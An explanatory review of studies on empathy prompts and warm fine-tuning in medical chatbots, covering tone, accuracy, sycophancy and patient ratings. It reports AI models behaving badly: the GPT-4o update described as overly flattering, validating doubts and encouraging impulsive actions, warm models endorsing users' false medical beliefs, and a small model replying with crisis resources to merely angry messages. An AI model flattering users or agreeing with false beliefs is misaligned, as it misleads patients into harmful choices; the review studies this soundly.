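Word counts can miss differences that readers would notice, as an older experiment suggests. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral to answer 120 Reddit posts as an empathic peer supporter. The share of positive emotion words didn't differ significantly between the three models, but their styles did. GPT-4 often used "completely understandable" and suggested seeking help. Llama 2 wrote "hey", "oh" and "totally" and was the only one to use emojis, while Mistral often wrote apologies such as "sorry to hear". A simple classifier using common words, word pairs and emojis could identify which model had written a reply, with F1 scores from 0.86 to 0.96.

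About 200 raters gave GPT-4 and Llama 2 nearly the same empathy score, 4.04 and 4.02 out of 5, and gave Mistral 3.74. A hospital might still object to the emojis, and these models are now long out of date, but the experiment shows that two models can respond to an empathy prompt in very different styles and seem about equally empathetic to readers.

In a smaller experiment with 15 posts, Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to draft one reply with a very high level of empathic understanding and one with a very low level. The low version scored 2.21 and the high version 4.14. The high version's score was not significantly better than the 4.09 for the ordinary prompt, which already asked for an empathic reply.

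### Which explanations have researchers tested?

The most plausible explanation for the differences is post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. Shi and colleagues come closest to testing this. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with no warmth added, its CounselBench score fell from 3.95 to 3.04. When they instead used the same conversations rewritten in a warm tone, the score was 4.00. The model's size didn't change, so training alone can shift a model's starting tone by almost a full point. The experiment doesn't show whether training also changes how the model responds to an empathy prompt.

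Post-training largely creates a model's default persona, the manner it has without instructions, so the persona isn't a competing explanation. It mainly determines how much a prompt can change the tone. GPT-4's tiny gain from 4.09 to 4.14 fits this account, as does Claude's large drop in very negative answers on MedQuAD. However, neither experiment varied the persona while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

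*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of model size more directly, though only its effect on tone under a shared prompt. It had 18 models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, and another language model scored how well they responded to the patients' emotions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the score rose from 1.74 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 3.50 for the largest, with 72 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it rose only from 3.03 with one billion parameters to 3.11 or 3.17 with 70 billion, depending on the version. Size evidently matters in some families and not in others, so it can't be a general explanation.

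Size may also affect how strongly a model reacts to a patient's anxiety. Yao and colleagues simulated both anxious and neutral patients. Among six Qwen models, the smaller ones changed their communication strategies more when the patient was anxious (the correlation between size and this sensitivity was −0.91). The researchers interpreted this as overreaction by the small models. If they are right, a small model with an empathy prompt might be too effusive with a frightened patient whom a larger model would answer calmly, but the simulation did not include such a prompt.

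Models also differ in how literally they follow instructions. Lee and colleagues asked for 100 to 150 words, and the replies averaged 137 words for Mistral, 186 for GPT-4 and 219 for Llama 2. In the experiment by Barone and colleagues, GPT-5 went furthest in following the instruction to be formal, so its MedQuAD answers had the most room to become simpler under the plain-language prompt. A model that follows instructions very closely will show a large difference between almost any two prompts. It is therefore easy to steer, but careless wording also does more harm to its answers. This explanation fits many of the results, but none of these studies varied this trait on its own.

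Refusal habits are the least tested of the five. They seem to account for Gemini's missing answers and perhaps for some of Claude's hedging, but this evidence arose incidentally, from a prompt that was missing information. A proper test would give each model the same questions with and without enough background to answer them, and then add the empathy prompt to both versions.

### When the model changes but the prompt stays the same

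Suppliers replace their models regularly, so an operator can run into all these differences without choosing a new model. *The Effect of Emotional Explicitness on Cognitive and Affective Empathy* (Uzun, 2026), a small but well-controlled student thesis at Leiden University, compared two successive versions of an open model, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, both with seven billion parameters. Each version answered 24 emotional scenarios, once with the person's feeling implicit and once with it named. The prompt asked only for a reply of up to 150 words and didn't mention empathy.

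In Uzun's study, sixteen raters who didn't know which version had written a reply found OLMo-3 more empathic than the older version, both in understanding the person's feelings and in expressing care. Only the older version had a noticeable gap between the two qualities. Size can't explain the difference between the versions. Post-training might, but the developers may also have changed other parts of the training. Ratings were also higher when the user named the feeling, so both the user's wording and the model's version affected perceived empathy, even without an empathy prompt.

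A newer model can be less warm than its predecessor. In the discharge simulation by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.62 for responding to emotions, the highest of all 18 models, while GPT-5-mini, from OpenAI's next generation, scored 2.82. GPT-5-mini covered more of the discharge information (4.96 compared with 4.68) and left the simulated patients slightly better able to answer questions about their care. A hospital that upgraded for those reasons would have got a more thorough but less warm assistant, and a prompt written for the old model might no longer have been strong enough.

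A model can also become more agreeable while keeping the same name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive, according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company itself called the updated model "overly flattering or agreeable", and on 28 April it began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

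Suppose a clinic had tuned an instruction such as "be encouraging and validate the patient's feelings" on the earlier, more balanced version. After the update, the same instruction would have gone to a model that already agreed too readily. If a patient wrote that they felt fine and wanted to stop their blood pressure tablets, the updated model might have encouraged them where the earlier version would have advised caution. A test of the prompt from the previous week would have been out of date, even though the clinic had changed nothing.

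Developers who use a model through an API can often avoid silent updates by requesting a dated version, as Lee and colleagues did with a GPT-4 Turbo release from November 2023. The prompt then keeps running on the version it was tested with until the supplier retires that version, when the operator must test the prompt again on a new one.

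## Does a warmer tone cost medical accuracy?

A warmer tone can reduce medical accuracy, but the size of the loss varies a lot between models. The clearest losses occurred in models that researchers retrained to be warm. A system prompt asking for warmth made one small model's medical answers much worse and hardly affected another's. The experiment by Barone and colleagues provides little evidence either way, although its expert ratings look alarming at first.

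### Similarity to the doctor's answer

Barone and colleagues base their claim that the "Empathy Prompt" preserves meaning on semantic fidelity, which hardly changed. To calculate it, they used a language model trained on biomedical text to turn each answer into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Semantic fidelity is the cosine of the angle between the chatbot's vector **a** and the doctor's vector **b**:

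cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Texts that discuss the same subject in similar words get similar vectors, even if one contains a dangerous mistake. "An adult can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day" and "An adult can take up to 14 grams of paracetamol a day" differ by one character, but following the second could be fatal. Barone and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses wrong doses and omitted clinical details. They say their discussion section supplements it with domain-specific analyses, but that section contains none.

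Vague answers can also score well. On MedQuAD, every system averaged about 0.78 or more, including Claude with the formal prompt, though Barone and colleagues describe Claude's answers under that prompt as cautious and hedged. If that description is right, an answer can avoid the question and score nearly as high as one that addresses it.

### Two experts' ratings

Medical experts also rated the answers from 1 to 5 for clinical accuracy and style, and gave the human reference answers full marks on both datasets. The arrows in the table run from the formal prompt to the "Empathy Prompt".

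| | MedQuAD, accuracy | iCliniqQAs, accuracy | iCliniqQAs, style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 5.0 → 4.0 | 3.0 → 2.0 | 3.5 → 3.5 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 5.0 → 4.5 | 2.5 → 1.5 | 3.0 → 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 3.0 → 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0 → 4.5 | 5.0 → 1.5 | 1.0 → 3.0 |

On patients' questions, accuracy fell for all four models. Claude's rating went from perfect to nearly the lowest possible score, while patients trusted its answers slightly more than before. Barone and colleagues don't discuss this fall. The accuracy ratings for Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2 dropped by a full point while their semantic fidelity stayed the same, which shows that semantic fidelity is a poor measure of accuracy.

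The standard deviations show that each of these ratings comes from only two scores. The same ratings from a large panel would be very worrying. The standard deviation of two scores *x* and *y* is |*x* − *y*|/√2, so scores one, two, three and four points apart give 0.71, 1.41, 2.12 and 2.83. Apart from zero, these are the only values in the expert columns. A value of 2.83 is possible only with two scores, because the standard deviation of three or more scores on a five-point scale can't exceed 2.31.

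Claude's 1.5 is therefore the average of a 1 and a 2. Each expert probably gave one score per condition, because averages over many answers would rarely have been whole numbers. A paired *t*-test, which treats the two experts as a sample of all experts, gives *p* = 0.09 even for the fall in Claude's score.

The two experts also disagreed sharply. When four of the models reworded the doctors' replies to patients, the mean accuracy rating for each was 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83, so one expert must have given each of these rewordings a 1 and the other a 5. Some entries in the tables are impossible, such as a mean of 4.00 with a deviation of 2.83, which would require scores of 2 and 6. It's also unclear whether the experts were human. Barone and colleagues refer to "simulated expert assessment" in one place and describe medical professionals filling in a Google Form in another.

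No model's accuracy rating rose on either dataset, which is weak evidence that a warmer tone reduces accuracy. But the "Empathy Prompt" also asks for plain language, so any loss of accuracy could come from simplification instead. For example, a formal answer might tell a patient with kidney disease to avoid non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, while a simplified one might say "avoid painkillers", which wrongly rules out paracetamol.

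### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues provide much better evidence. They fine-tuned five models (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) to be warmer. To make the training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, making the style warmer without changing the content. Many companies use a similar process to make their chatbots sound friendlier, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). The researchers measured warmth mainly with SocioT Warmth, which agrees poorly with people's judgments of empathy, but human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

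The medical test used 500 medical exam questions from MedQA. Ibrahim and colleagues reworded the questions to sound more like a chatbot user's, for example by changing "A 15-year-old boy" to "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it matched the right answer, a lenient standard.

Warmth training raised the error rate on MedQA by 8.6 percentage points. It also added 8.4 points on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, after adjusting for the task and the model. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

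The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, as in "I'm feeling down about everything lately." When users stated a wrong answer as their own belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. This sycophancy matters a lot in medicine because patients often arrive with a diagnosis or a home remedy in mind. On their project page, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

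Warmth training affected some models much more than others, which the averages don't show. The next table shows how many percentage points it added to each model's error rate across all four tests. The figures are based on the appendix to Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 version.

| | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
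| Mistral-Small | 15 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen-32B | 10 | 21 | 13 | 28 |
| Llama-70B | 5 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

The warm versions of Qwen-32B and the two Llama models lost much more accuracy when the question expressed sadness, but those of Mistral-Small and GPT-4o did not. A developer who tested the warm Llama-8B only on plain questions would have found nothing wrong with it. GPT-4o lost the least accuracy overall, which is mildly reassuring because it is the closest of the five to a commercial chatbot. All five models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

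Refusals may explain part of the increase in medical errors. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded them from the MedQA error rates. Across all versions of the questions, the original Llama-70B and Llama-8B declined 633 and 708 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm models declined 50 and 56. If the originals mostly declined hard questions, the warm models made some of their errors on questions the originals had skipped. This could account for at most four or five percentage points of the increase in these two models. The other three models rarely declined before or after the training, so refusals can't explain the increase in their errors.

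### Was it the warmth or the training?

Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth was the root cause. Training an existing model on new text can damage skills that the text doesn't exercise, whatever its tone. They call this distribution shift. In this case, the training conversations were long and varied, while the tests consisted of single factual questions.

To test this explanation, they built a larger version of the training data, with 15,870 conversations. They trained three models, each with about eight billion parameters, once on ChatGPT's original answers and once on warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MedQA and on Medical-o1, a set of medical reasoning questions that require a written answer.

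| | MedQA: original | No added tone | Warm | Medical-o1: original | No added tone | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 57 | 56 | 43 | 42 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 63 | 62 | 49 | 37 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68 | 58 | 59 | 47 | 37 | 37 |

Ordinary training caused most of the drop in accuracy here. Warm rewriting changed it by at most two more points, and in one case the warm version scored slightly higher.

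However, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained cold-style versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations as a control. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. If the conversations themselves had caused the harm, the cold models' error rates should have risen in the same way.

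That argument is good but not decisive, because a cold rewrite isn't neutral. Let *D* be the effect on accuracy of training on the conversations, *W* the additional effect of a warm style and *C* the additional effect of a cold one. The total change in accuracy is then:

- *D* + *W* for the warm model
- *D* + *C* for the cold model
- *D* for a model trained with no added tone

Suppose training on the conversations lowers a model's score by five points and the cold style raises it by five. The cold model would then score the same as the original, hiding the harm from the conversations. This is plausible, since cold training improved Llama-70B by seven points on plain questions. Comparing the warm and cold models gives *W* − *C*, which shows that style matters but not how much of the difference comes from warmth. Measuring *D* directly requires the third kind of model, which Ibrahim and colleagues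 didn't train. The cold GPT-4o was also trained at a lower learning rate than the warm one, so its training may have changed it less.

The results from Shi and colleagues don't show how large *D* was in the earlier experiment either. Their models were trained on about five times as many conversations in total, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was twice that of the earlier open models. Their models were also smaller than those in the cold-tone control. These differences probably made forgetting more likely. Their comparison is also confounded, because a language model rewrote the warm answers but not the original ones, and the rewriting may have improved the warm answers.

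The format of the tests could explain some of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used MedQA as a multiple-choice test. Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge for four of their five models, but large losses when the models answered in their own words. A model may pick the right answer from a list and still fail to state it plainly to a worried person. But Medical-o1 requires written answers, and warm rewriting made little difference on that test.

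Both explanations are probably partly right, and how much each contributes depends on the model and the amount of training. Training Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on the unaltered conversations, with Ibrahim and colleagues' settings, would settle much of the dispute.

### What happens when a prompt asks for warmth?

Distribution shift from fine-tuning can't explain the effects of a system prompt, because a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

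Ibrahim and colleagues gave their supportive-friend prompt to the original versions of Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. The accuracy losses were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, both when users stated false beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues report averages across the four tests for 18 conditions, which combine different emotions, relationships and stakes with and without a false belief. Of the two open models, Qwen-32B made more errors in all 18 conditions, with an increase of 4 points on plain questions and as much as 12 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B made fewer errors in 15 conditions, including 4 points fewer on plain questions. The 12-point loss for Llama-70B probably comes from a single test, since its largest loss averaged across the four tests was under 4 points. These averages also mix medical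 questions with trivia and conspiracy theories, so they don't show how much medical accuracy changed.

Shi and colleagues do report medical results for prompts, from their experiment with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | GPT-4o-mini, Medical-o1 | Llama, MedQA | Llama, Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 75.6 | 60.9 | 55.0 | 43.4 |
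| Light | 76.2 | 61.1 | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| Moderate | 75.2 | 63.6 | 53.0 | 39.6 |
| Extreme | 74.4 | 62.1 | 51.6 | 33.7 |
| Supportive friend | 73.2 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 21.7 |

With the supportive-friend prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered 12 fewer of the 500 MedQA questions correctly than with the minimal prompt, and about 17 more of the 700 Medical-o1 questions. Both changes could be due to chance. Llama answered 62 fewer MedQA questions correctly, a drop that is statistically significant no matter which individual answers changed, and its score on Medical-o1 halved.

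The light prompt did not reduce either model's medical accuracy. Llama's accuracy began to fall with the moderate prompt and fell further as the prompts got stronger, so an operator might get a friendlier tone without losing accuracy by using a light prompt. But Llama-3.1-8B is small and old, and the GPT-4o-mini results suggest that a stronger model can be much warmer without becoming noticeably less accurate.

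Warmth may not be the only reason Llama's medical accuracy collapsed. The same supportive-friend prompt raised its score on school maths problems from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning. The minimal prompt's instruction to be concise may also have stopped it from working through the problems. Ibrahim and colleagues measured 77% for the same model on the same maths test when they let it reason step by step. A system prompt evidently changes how a small model approaches a question as well as its tone.

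Prompt length alone probably doesn't explain why Llama scored lower on MedQA with the supportive-friend prompt. That prompt is much longer than the minimal one, and a long prompt might distract a small model, but Llama did better with the fairly long prompts that asked for warmth only in some situations.

The results on other skills were just as uneven. GPT-4o-mini's maths score fell with every step up in warmth, from 91.5% to 84.6%. Its trivia score dropped from 73.2% to 62.0% with the supportive-friend prompt, but the trivia test requires an exact match, so a chatty rewording of a correct answer may have been marked wrong. The same prompt lowered Llama's score on common misconceptions from 74.3% to 57.9% but slightly raised its trivia score.

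### Sycophancy under a warm prompt

Shi and colleagues found that warm prompts didn't make either model more sycophantic, but their test left almost no room for an increase. The test has 900 multiple-choice questions about philosophy, language research and politics. In each question the user expresses an opinion, and the model counts as sycophantic if it picks the answer that matches. GPT-4o-mini picked the matching answer 93% of the time with the minimal prompt and 92% with the supportive-friend prompt. Llama picked it 96% and 95% of the time.

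These are also mostly matters of opinion. But a patient who believes that antibiotics will cure their flu is wrong, and agreeing with them could do harm. The false-belief test that Ibrahim and colleagues used is closer to this situation, and the warm prompt clearly made Qwen-32B do worse on it.

### Medical questions in emotional messages

Patients often express emotions that are missing from medical exam questions. Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to test whether emotion in a user's message reduces a model's accuracy. They took 1,664 questions from ten datasets and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, which gave 13,312 emotional versions. The added sentences didn't change the original questions or their correct answers. The medical part has 200 questions from MedQA and 100 from Medical-o1.

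The test covered three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and the small DeepSeek-R1: the original, one fine-tuned to always be warm, and one fine-tuned to adapt its tone to the topic. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, and each arrow runs from the score on plain questions to the score on emotional ones.

| | MedQA | Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 61 → 65 | 43 → 29 |
| Llama, warm | 64 → 63 | 53 → 49 |
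| Llama, adaptive | 64 → 63 | 50 → 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 70 → 67 | 51 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, warm | 68 → 65 | 51 → 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1, adaptive | 62 → 64 | 44 → 47 |

Emotion made little difference on MedQA, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains only the choice. On Medical-o1, five of the six versions did worse. Shi and colleagues call medical reasoning "consistently vulnerable", but most of these changes are only three to six points on 100 distinct questions, so chance could explain them.

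The original Llama is the exception. Its score was 42% when the emotional sentence came before the question, almost the same as without emotion, but fell to 17% when the sentence came after. Shi and colleagues report that the model sometimes responded with crisis-support resources instead of an answer. One of their desperate sentences describes "drowning in despair with no way to break free", and mentioning a crisis line is a sensible reply to that, even though the test counts a reply without the medical answer as a failure. But angry sentences lowered the score to 26%, almost as much as desperate ones (25%), so the model's caution wasn't always sensible.

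Warm training didn't make the models more fragile in this test. The warm Llama lost 4 points on Medical-o1, compared with 14 for the original. Differences in training data may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that sadness increases the errors of warm models. The models fine-tuned for EMOFACT had trained on 1,000 medical questions from the same two sources as the test, which may have taught them to answer such questions regardless of what else the message contained. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models only on general conversations.

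EMOFACT doesn't combine an emotional user with a warm system prompt, which is the situation an empathy prompt creates. Ibrahim and colleagues tested that combination, though not only on medical questions. When the user was sad, the warm prompt raised Qwen-32B's error rate by 5 points and lowered Llama-70B's by 2. When the user was sad and stated a false belief, it raised both error rates, by 10 points for Qwen and 4 for Llama. An operator who tests a warm prompt only on calm, neutral questions could easily miss this increase, so the test set should include patients who are both upset and mistaken.

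## Do patients want a warmer answer, and does it help them?

Readers of medical answers usually prefer the warmer ones and say they trust them more. No trial seems to have isolated the effect of a tone instruction on patients' anxiety, understanding or use of care, so it is unknown whether warmer answers help patients.

### How patients rated the "Empathy Prompt"

Barone and colleagues showed patients about 30 questions, each followed by the competing answers in random order, without saying who or what had written them. The patients rated from 1 to 5 how easy each answer was to understand, whether they would trust it in a real medical situation, and whether its tone felt supportive and reassuring. The arrows run from the formal prompt to the "Empathy Prompt".

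| | MedQuAD, trust | MedQuAD, tone | iCliniqQAs, trust | iCliniqQAs, tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference answers | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Mixtral | 3.8 → 4.6 | 3.7 → 4.8 | 4.30 → 4.40 | 4.25 → 4.35 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 3.5 → 4.4 | 3.6 → 4.5 | 4.20 → 4.55 | 4.15 → 4.50 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 → 4.2 | 2.3 → 3.8 | 4.70 → 4.85 | 4.75 → 4.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.4 → 3.8 | 3.1 → 3.8 | 4.65 → 4.75 | 4.70 → 4.80 |

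On MedQuAD, trust rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points for all four models. On iCliniqQAs it rose by only 0.1 to 0.35, and Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2 still scored below the doctors. There was little room for improvement on iCliniqQAs, where the doctors' ratings averaged 4.60 with a standard deviation of 0.50. The lowest possible standard deviation for whole-number ratings with that average is 0.49, which occurs only when every rating is a 4 or a 5, so almost nobody gave the doctors less than a 4.

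Patients gave the official MedQuAD answers the lowest trust score, although the experts gave them full marks. Patients probably marked these answers down because they were reference text rather than replies, so the changes within each model are more informative than comparisons with the official answers.

Easier reading doesn't fully explain those changes. Mixtral's MedQuAD answers became only one school grade easier, but patients' rating of how easy they were to understand rose from 4.1 to 4.7. GPT-5's answers became almost seven grades easier, but their rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.5. On iCliniqQAs, each system's three patient ratings are within 0.15 of each other, which suggests that patients based all three on one overall impression. If so, the trust score there adds little information beyond the tone score.

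Barone and colleagues don't say how many patients took part, so readers can't tell whether a gain of 0.1 is more than chance. The MedQuAD figures are also hard to interpret. Mixtral's average tone rating of 4.8 has a standard deviation of 0.10, but whole-number ratings with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.40. The 0.10 is probably the spread of averages, perhaps one per patient. If each patient rated every version of every answer, they gave about 1,200 ratings to about 400 answers and may have become careless.

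### More trust in less accurate answers

On patients' own questions, trust rose and the experts' accuracy scores fell for all four models. Only two experts scored the answers, so the fall may not be real. If it is, patients didn't notice it, and most patients can judge a medical answer only by how it sounds.

Suppose 100 patients each get an answer, 10 of the answers are wrong, and 60% of patients follow the advice whether it is right or wrong. Six people then follow bad advice and 54 follow good advice. If a warmer tone raises the 60% to 80% and changes nothing else, 8 people follow bad advice and 72 follow good advice, which is probably an improvement. But if the warmer tone also raises the number of wrong answers from 10 to 15, 68 people follow good advice and 12 follow bad advice, twice as many as with the original tone.

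Extra trust is most useful when patients place it in accurate answers. Barone and colleagues report only averages for each system, so their results can't show whether patients trusted a model's accurate answers more than its inaccurate ones.

A single question about trust can also miss that some patients judge a chatbot's emotional support separately from its information. *Collective Voice* (2025) describes a study of two chatbots for people recovering from eating disorders, one with the voice of a recovered peer and one with a neutral voice. Some participants valued the peer chatbot for emotional support but considered the neutral chatbot's information more reliable. One said that the peer chatbot's insistence on having had "the exact same experiences" reduced their trust in it.

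### What readers take for empathy

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall looked for features of the answers that might explain the ratings. They used 65 of the Reddit questions from the study by Ayers and colleagues. Research assistants, who didn't know which answers were the physician's and which were the chatbot's, scored each answer for 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Cohen's *d* is a standardised mean difference, and 0.8 or more counts as large.

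| Feature | Chatbot | Physician | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Seeming hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

The chatbot's advantages were largest in seeming attentive and unhurried, and smaller in validation and reassurance, which empathy prompts usually ask for. Its longer answers probably account for some of this.

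The researchers then grouped the features and tested which groups correlated with higher empathy ratings from 1,454 online participants. Two groups did for the chatbot's answers. One combined validation, reassurance, listening and similar features, and the other combined collaborative language with not seeming hurried. All the groups together explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' answers but only 22% for the chatbot's, perhaps because the chatbot's answers were so alike. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding a validating sentence to an answer would raise its rating.

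Participants also rated the chatbot's answers higher when they thought a physician had written them. Each participant read one answer and was told, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. The chatbot's answers scored 3.65 for empathy when attributed to a physician and 3.30 when attributed to a chatbot. For trust, the scores were 3.94 and 3.58. People who use a medical chatbot normally know what it is, so the blinded patients in the main experiment may have given higher ratings than real users would.

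Few of these studies asked people who were ill. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) recruited 45 people with a current or past cancer diagnosis at a Toronto hospital. Each rated the answers to ten cancer questions from Reddit. Physicians averaged 2.01 out of 5 for empathy, the first version of Claude 3.35, and the second version 3.72. The second version's average rose to 4.11 when it was given two further prompts, as part of a chain-of-thought method meant to draw out empathy.

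That last step is some evidence that patients notice the effect of empathy instructions. The extra prompts also lengthened the answers, from 152 words to 187, but length can't fully explain the difference in ratings. The first version of Claude wrote 192 words and scored lower than both, and the second version's longer answers didn't score higher than its shorter ones. Readability made no difference to the ratings for any source of answers.

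Three physicians had already rated some of the same answers. Their scores were slightly higher than the patients', with 2.24 for other physicians' answers and 3.51 for the first Claude's. Both groups preferred the chatbot. Chen and colleagues had planned for 200 patients but stopped at 45 because the gap between chatbots and physicians was already clear. The sample was mostly white, male and over 65. The paper's effect sizes are also unusable, since the largest (3.46) is for the smallest difference, between the second Claude with and without the extra prompts.

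### The same comfort for everyone

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the high ratings come from a popular formula that models have learned and use nearly every time. The researchers divided supportive writing into ten tactics, such as validation, paraphrasing, advice, questioning and self-disclosure, and marked where each occurred in replies to Reddit posts from people seeking support. The posts were not medical questions.

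Models' replies typically begin by paraphrasing the problem and validating the person's feelings, in either order, sometimes after an expression of feeling ("I'm so sorry to hear that"). Advice and information follow, mixed with more paraphrasing and an occasional encouraging remark. The researchers wrote this sequence as a regular expression, a formula for matching patterns in text. It matched 83% to 90% of replies from three models and 40% of those by people with a background in psychology. On a second set of posts, it matched 60% to 83% of replies from three newer models and only 6% of popular Reddit comments.

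The second comparison is the fairer test of the formula, because the researchers had built the formula on the first set. But the second comparison exaggerates how much people's comments vary, because the formula leaves out self-disclosure, which 68% of the Reddit comments contained. A comment that began with "I've been through this too" could never match the formula.

Readers liked the formula, rating the models' replies in the first set 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy and the human replies 3.71. Ratings of single replies don't measure how people react when they see the same opening many times, and Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable with use. Patients with diabetes who ask a chatbot questions every week would be a good group to test this with.

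The formula also does little to reveal what a patient fears. Only 1% to 11% of the first three models' replies contained a question about the person's feelings or situation.

### Which questions call for sympathy?

Randhawa and colleagues devised a scheme that separates emotional reactions, such as warmth or concern, from interpretations, which show an understanding of what the patient feels or is going through. A reply may need an interpretation if the patient states a feeling, describes hardship that affects their mood, or is distressed by uncertainty about a diagnosis or treatment. It needs neither if the patient asks a factual or hypothetical question or describes symptoms neutrally.

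The question "What is the use of Tylenol?" needs only facts, but the message "I am starting to get a little alarmed by this spotting after ovulation" calls for some warmth, even though the patient doesn't say outright that she is frightened.

The two annotators disagreed about how often empathy was appropriate. One thought an emotional reaction was appropriate for 45% of the 1,296 questions and the other for 58%. For interpretations, the figures were 43% and 61%. In a review of 50 questions where distress was at most implied, more than half could reasonably be read either way. If careful readers disagree this much about how much sympathy is right, no instruction can produce the right amount for every patient.

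GPT-4o labelled questions as needing sympathy more often than the annotators did. It marked 100 questions as serious enough for an emotional reaction when neither annotator had. The researchers examined 25 of these and agreed with GPT-4o's label in 40%, including complications after a liver transplant, which the annotators had not recognised as serious. In 44%, GPT-4o had overestimated the seriousness of vivid but minor complaints, such as a numb lip after dental treatment. The other 16% were borderline.

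A model with less guidance did much worse. Randhawa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 only a one-sentence definition of an emotional reaction and asked whether each question called for one. It scored 0.40, compared with 0.47 for random guessing and 0.92 for a small classifier trained on the annotators' labels. o1 is now old, but the result suggests that telling a model to "be empathetic when appropriate" leaves much of the judgment about what is appropriate to the model.

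Some people would rather have less warmth. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, asked 106 people who had volunteered for a fitness study whether they wanted a coaching chatbot to be more direct or more empathetic. Opinions varied widely but leaned towards direct. They mostly agreed that they wanted advice tailored to them.

### Sympathy at the wrong moment

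Judging whether a chatbot offers sympathy at the right point in a conversation takes more than a single answer. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 long conversations in which members of the public acted out a medical scenario and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ what to do. Two experts rated each conversation using an instrument designed to assess medical school applicants.

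The models sometimes responded to the first complaint with "sorry to hear", but often stopped expressing sympathy when they raised alarming possibilities. In one conversation, a new mother said she was exhausted and out of breath after minor activity. The chatbot replied that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack and listed further warning signs, but didn't acknowledge how frightening that might be.

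In another, the user described severe stomach pain, and the chatbot said the symptoms would probably be short-lived. After the user said they had lasted for months, it called the vomiting "a cause for concern" but didn't explain the change. The user asked twice how urgent it was. Both times, the chatbot began with "I'm sorry" and said it couldn't find the information. A program that counts sympathetic phrases might well have scored both replies as sympathetic.

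The experts were more worried that the models didn't do enough to organise the conversation, such as asking targeted questions and checking that the user had understood. None of the eight conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3 got a positive rating for this. Amelung and colleagues suggest improving how models gather information and put alarming statements in context, instead of training them to produce "superficial apologies and condolences".

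The study covered only twelve conversations, using models from 2024 and participants who weren't actually ill. It also didn't vary the models' instructions, so it doesn't show whether an empathy prompt would add the missing empathy at the alarming moment or just another "sorry" at the opening.

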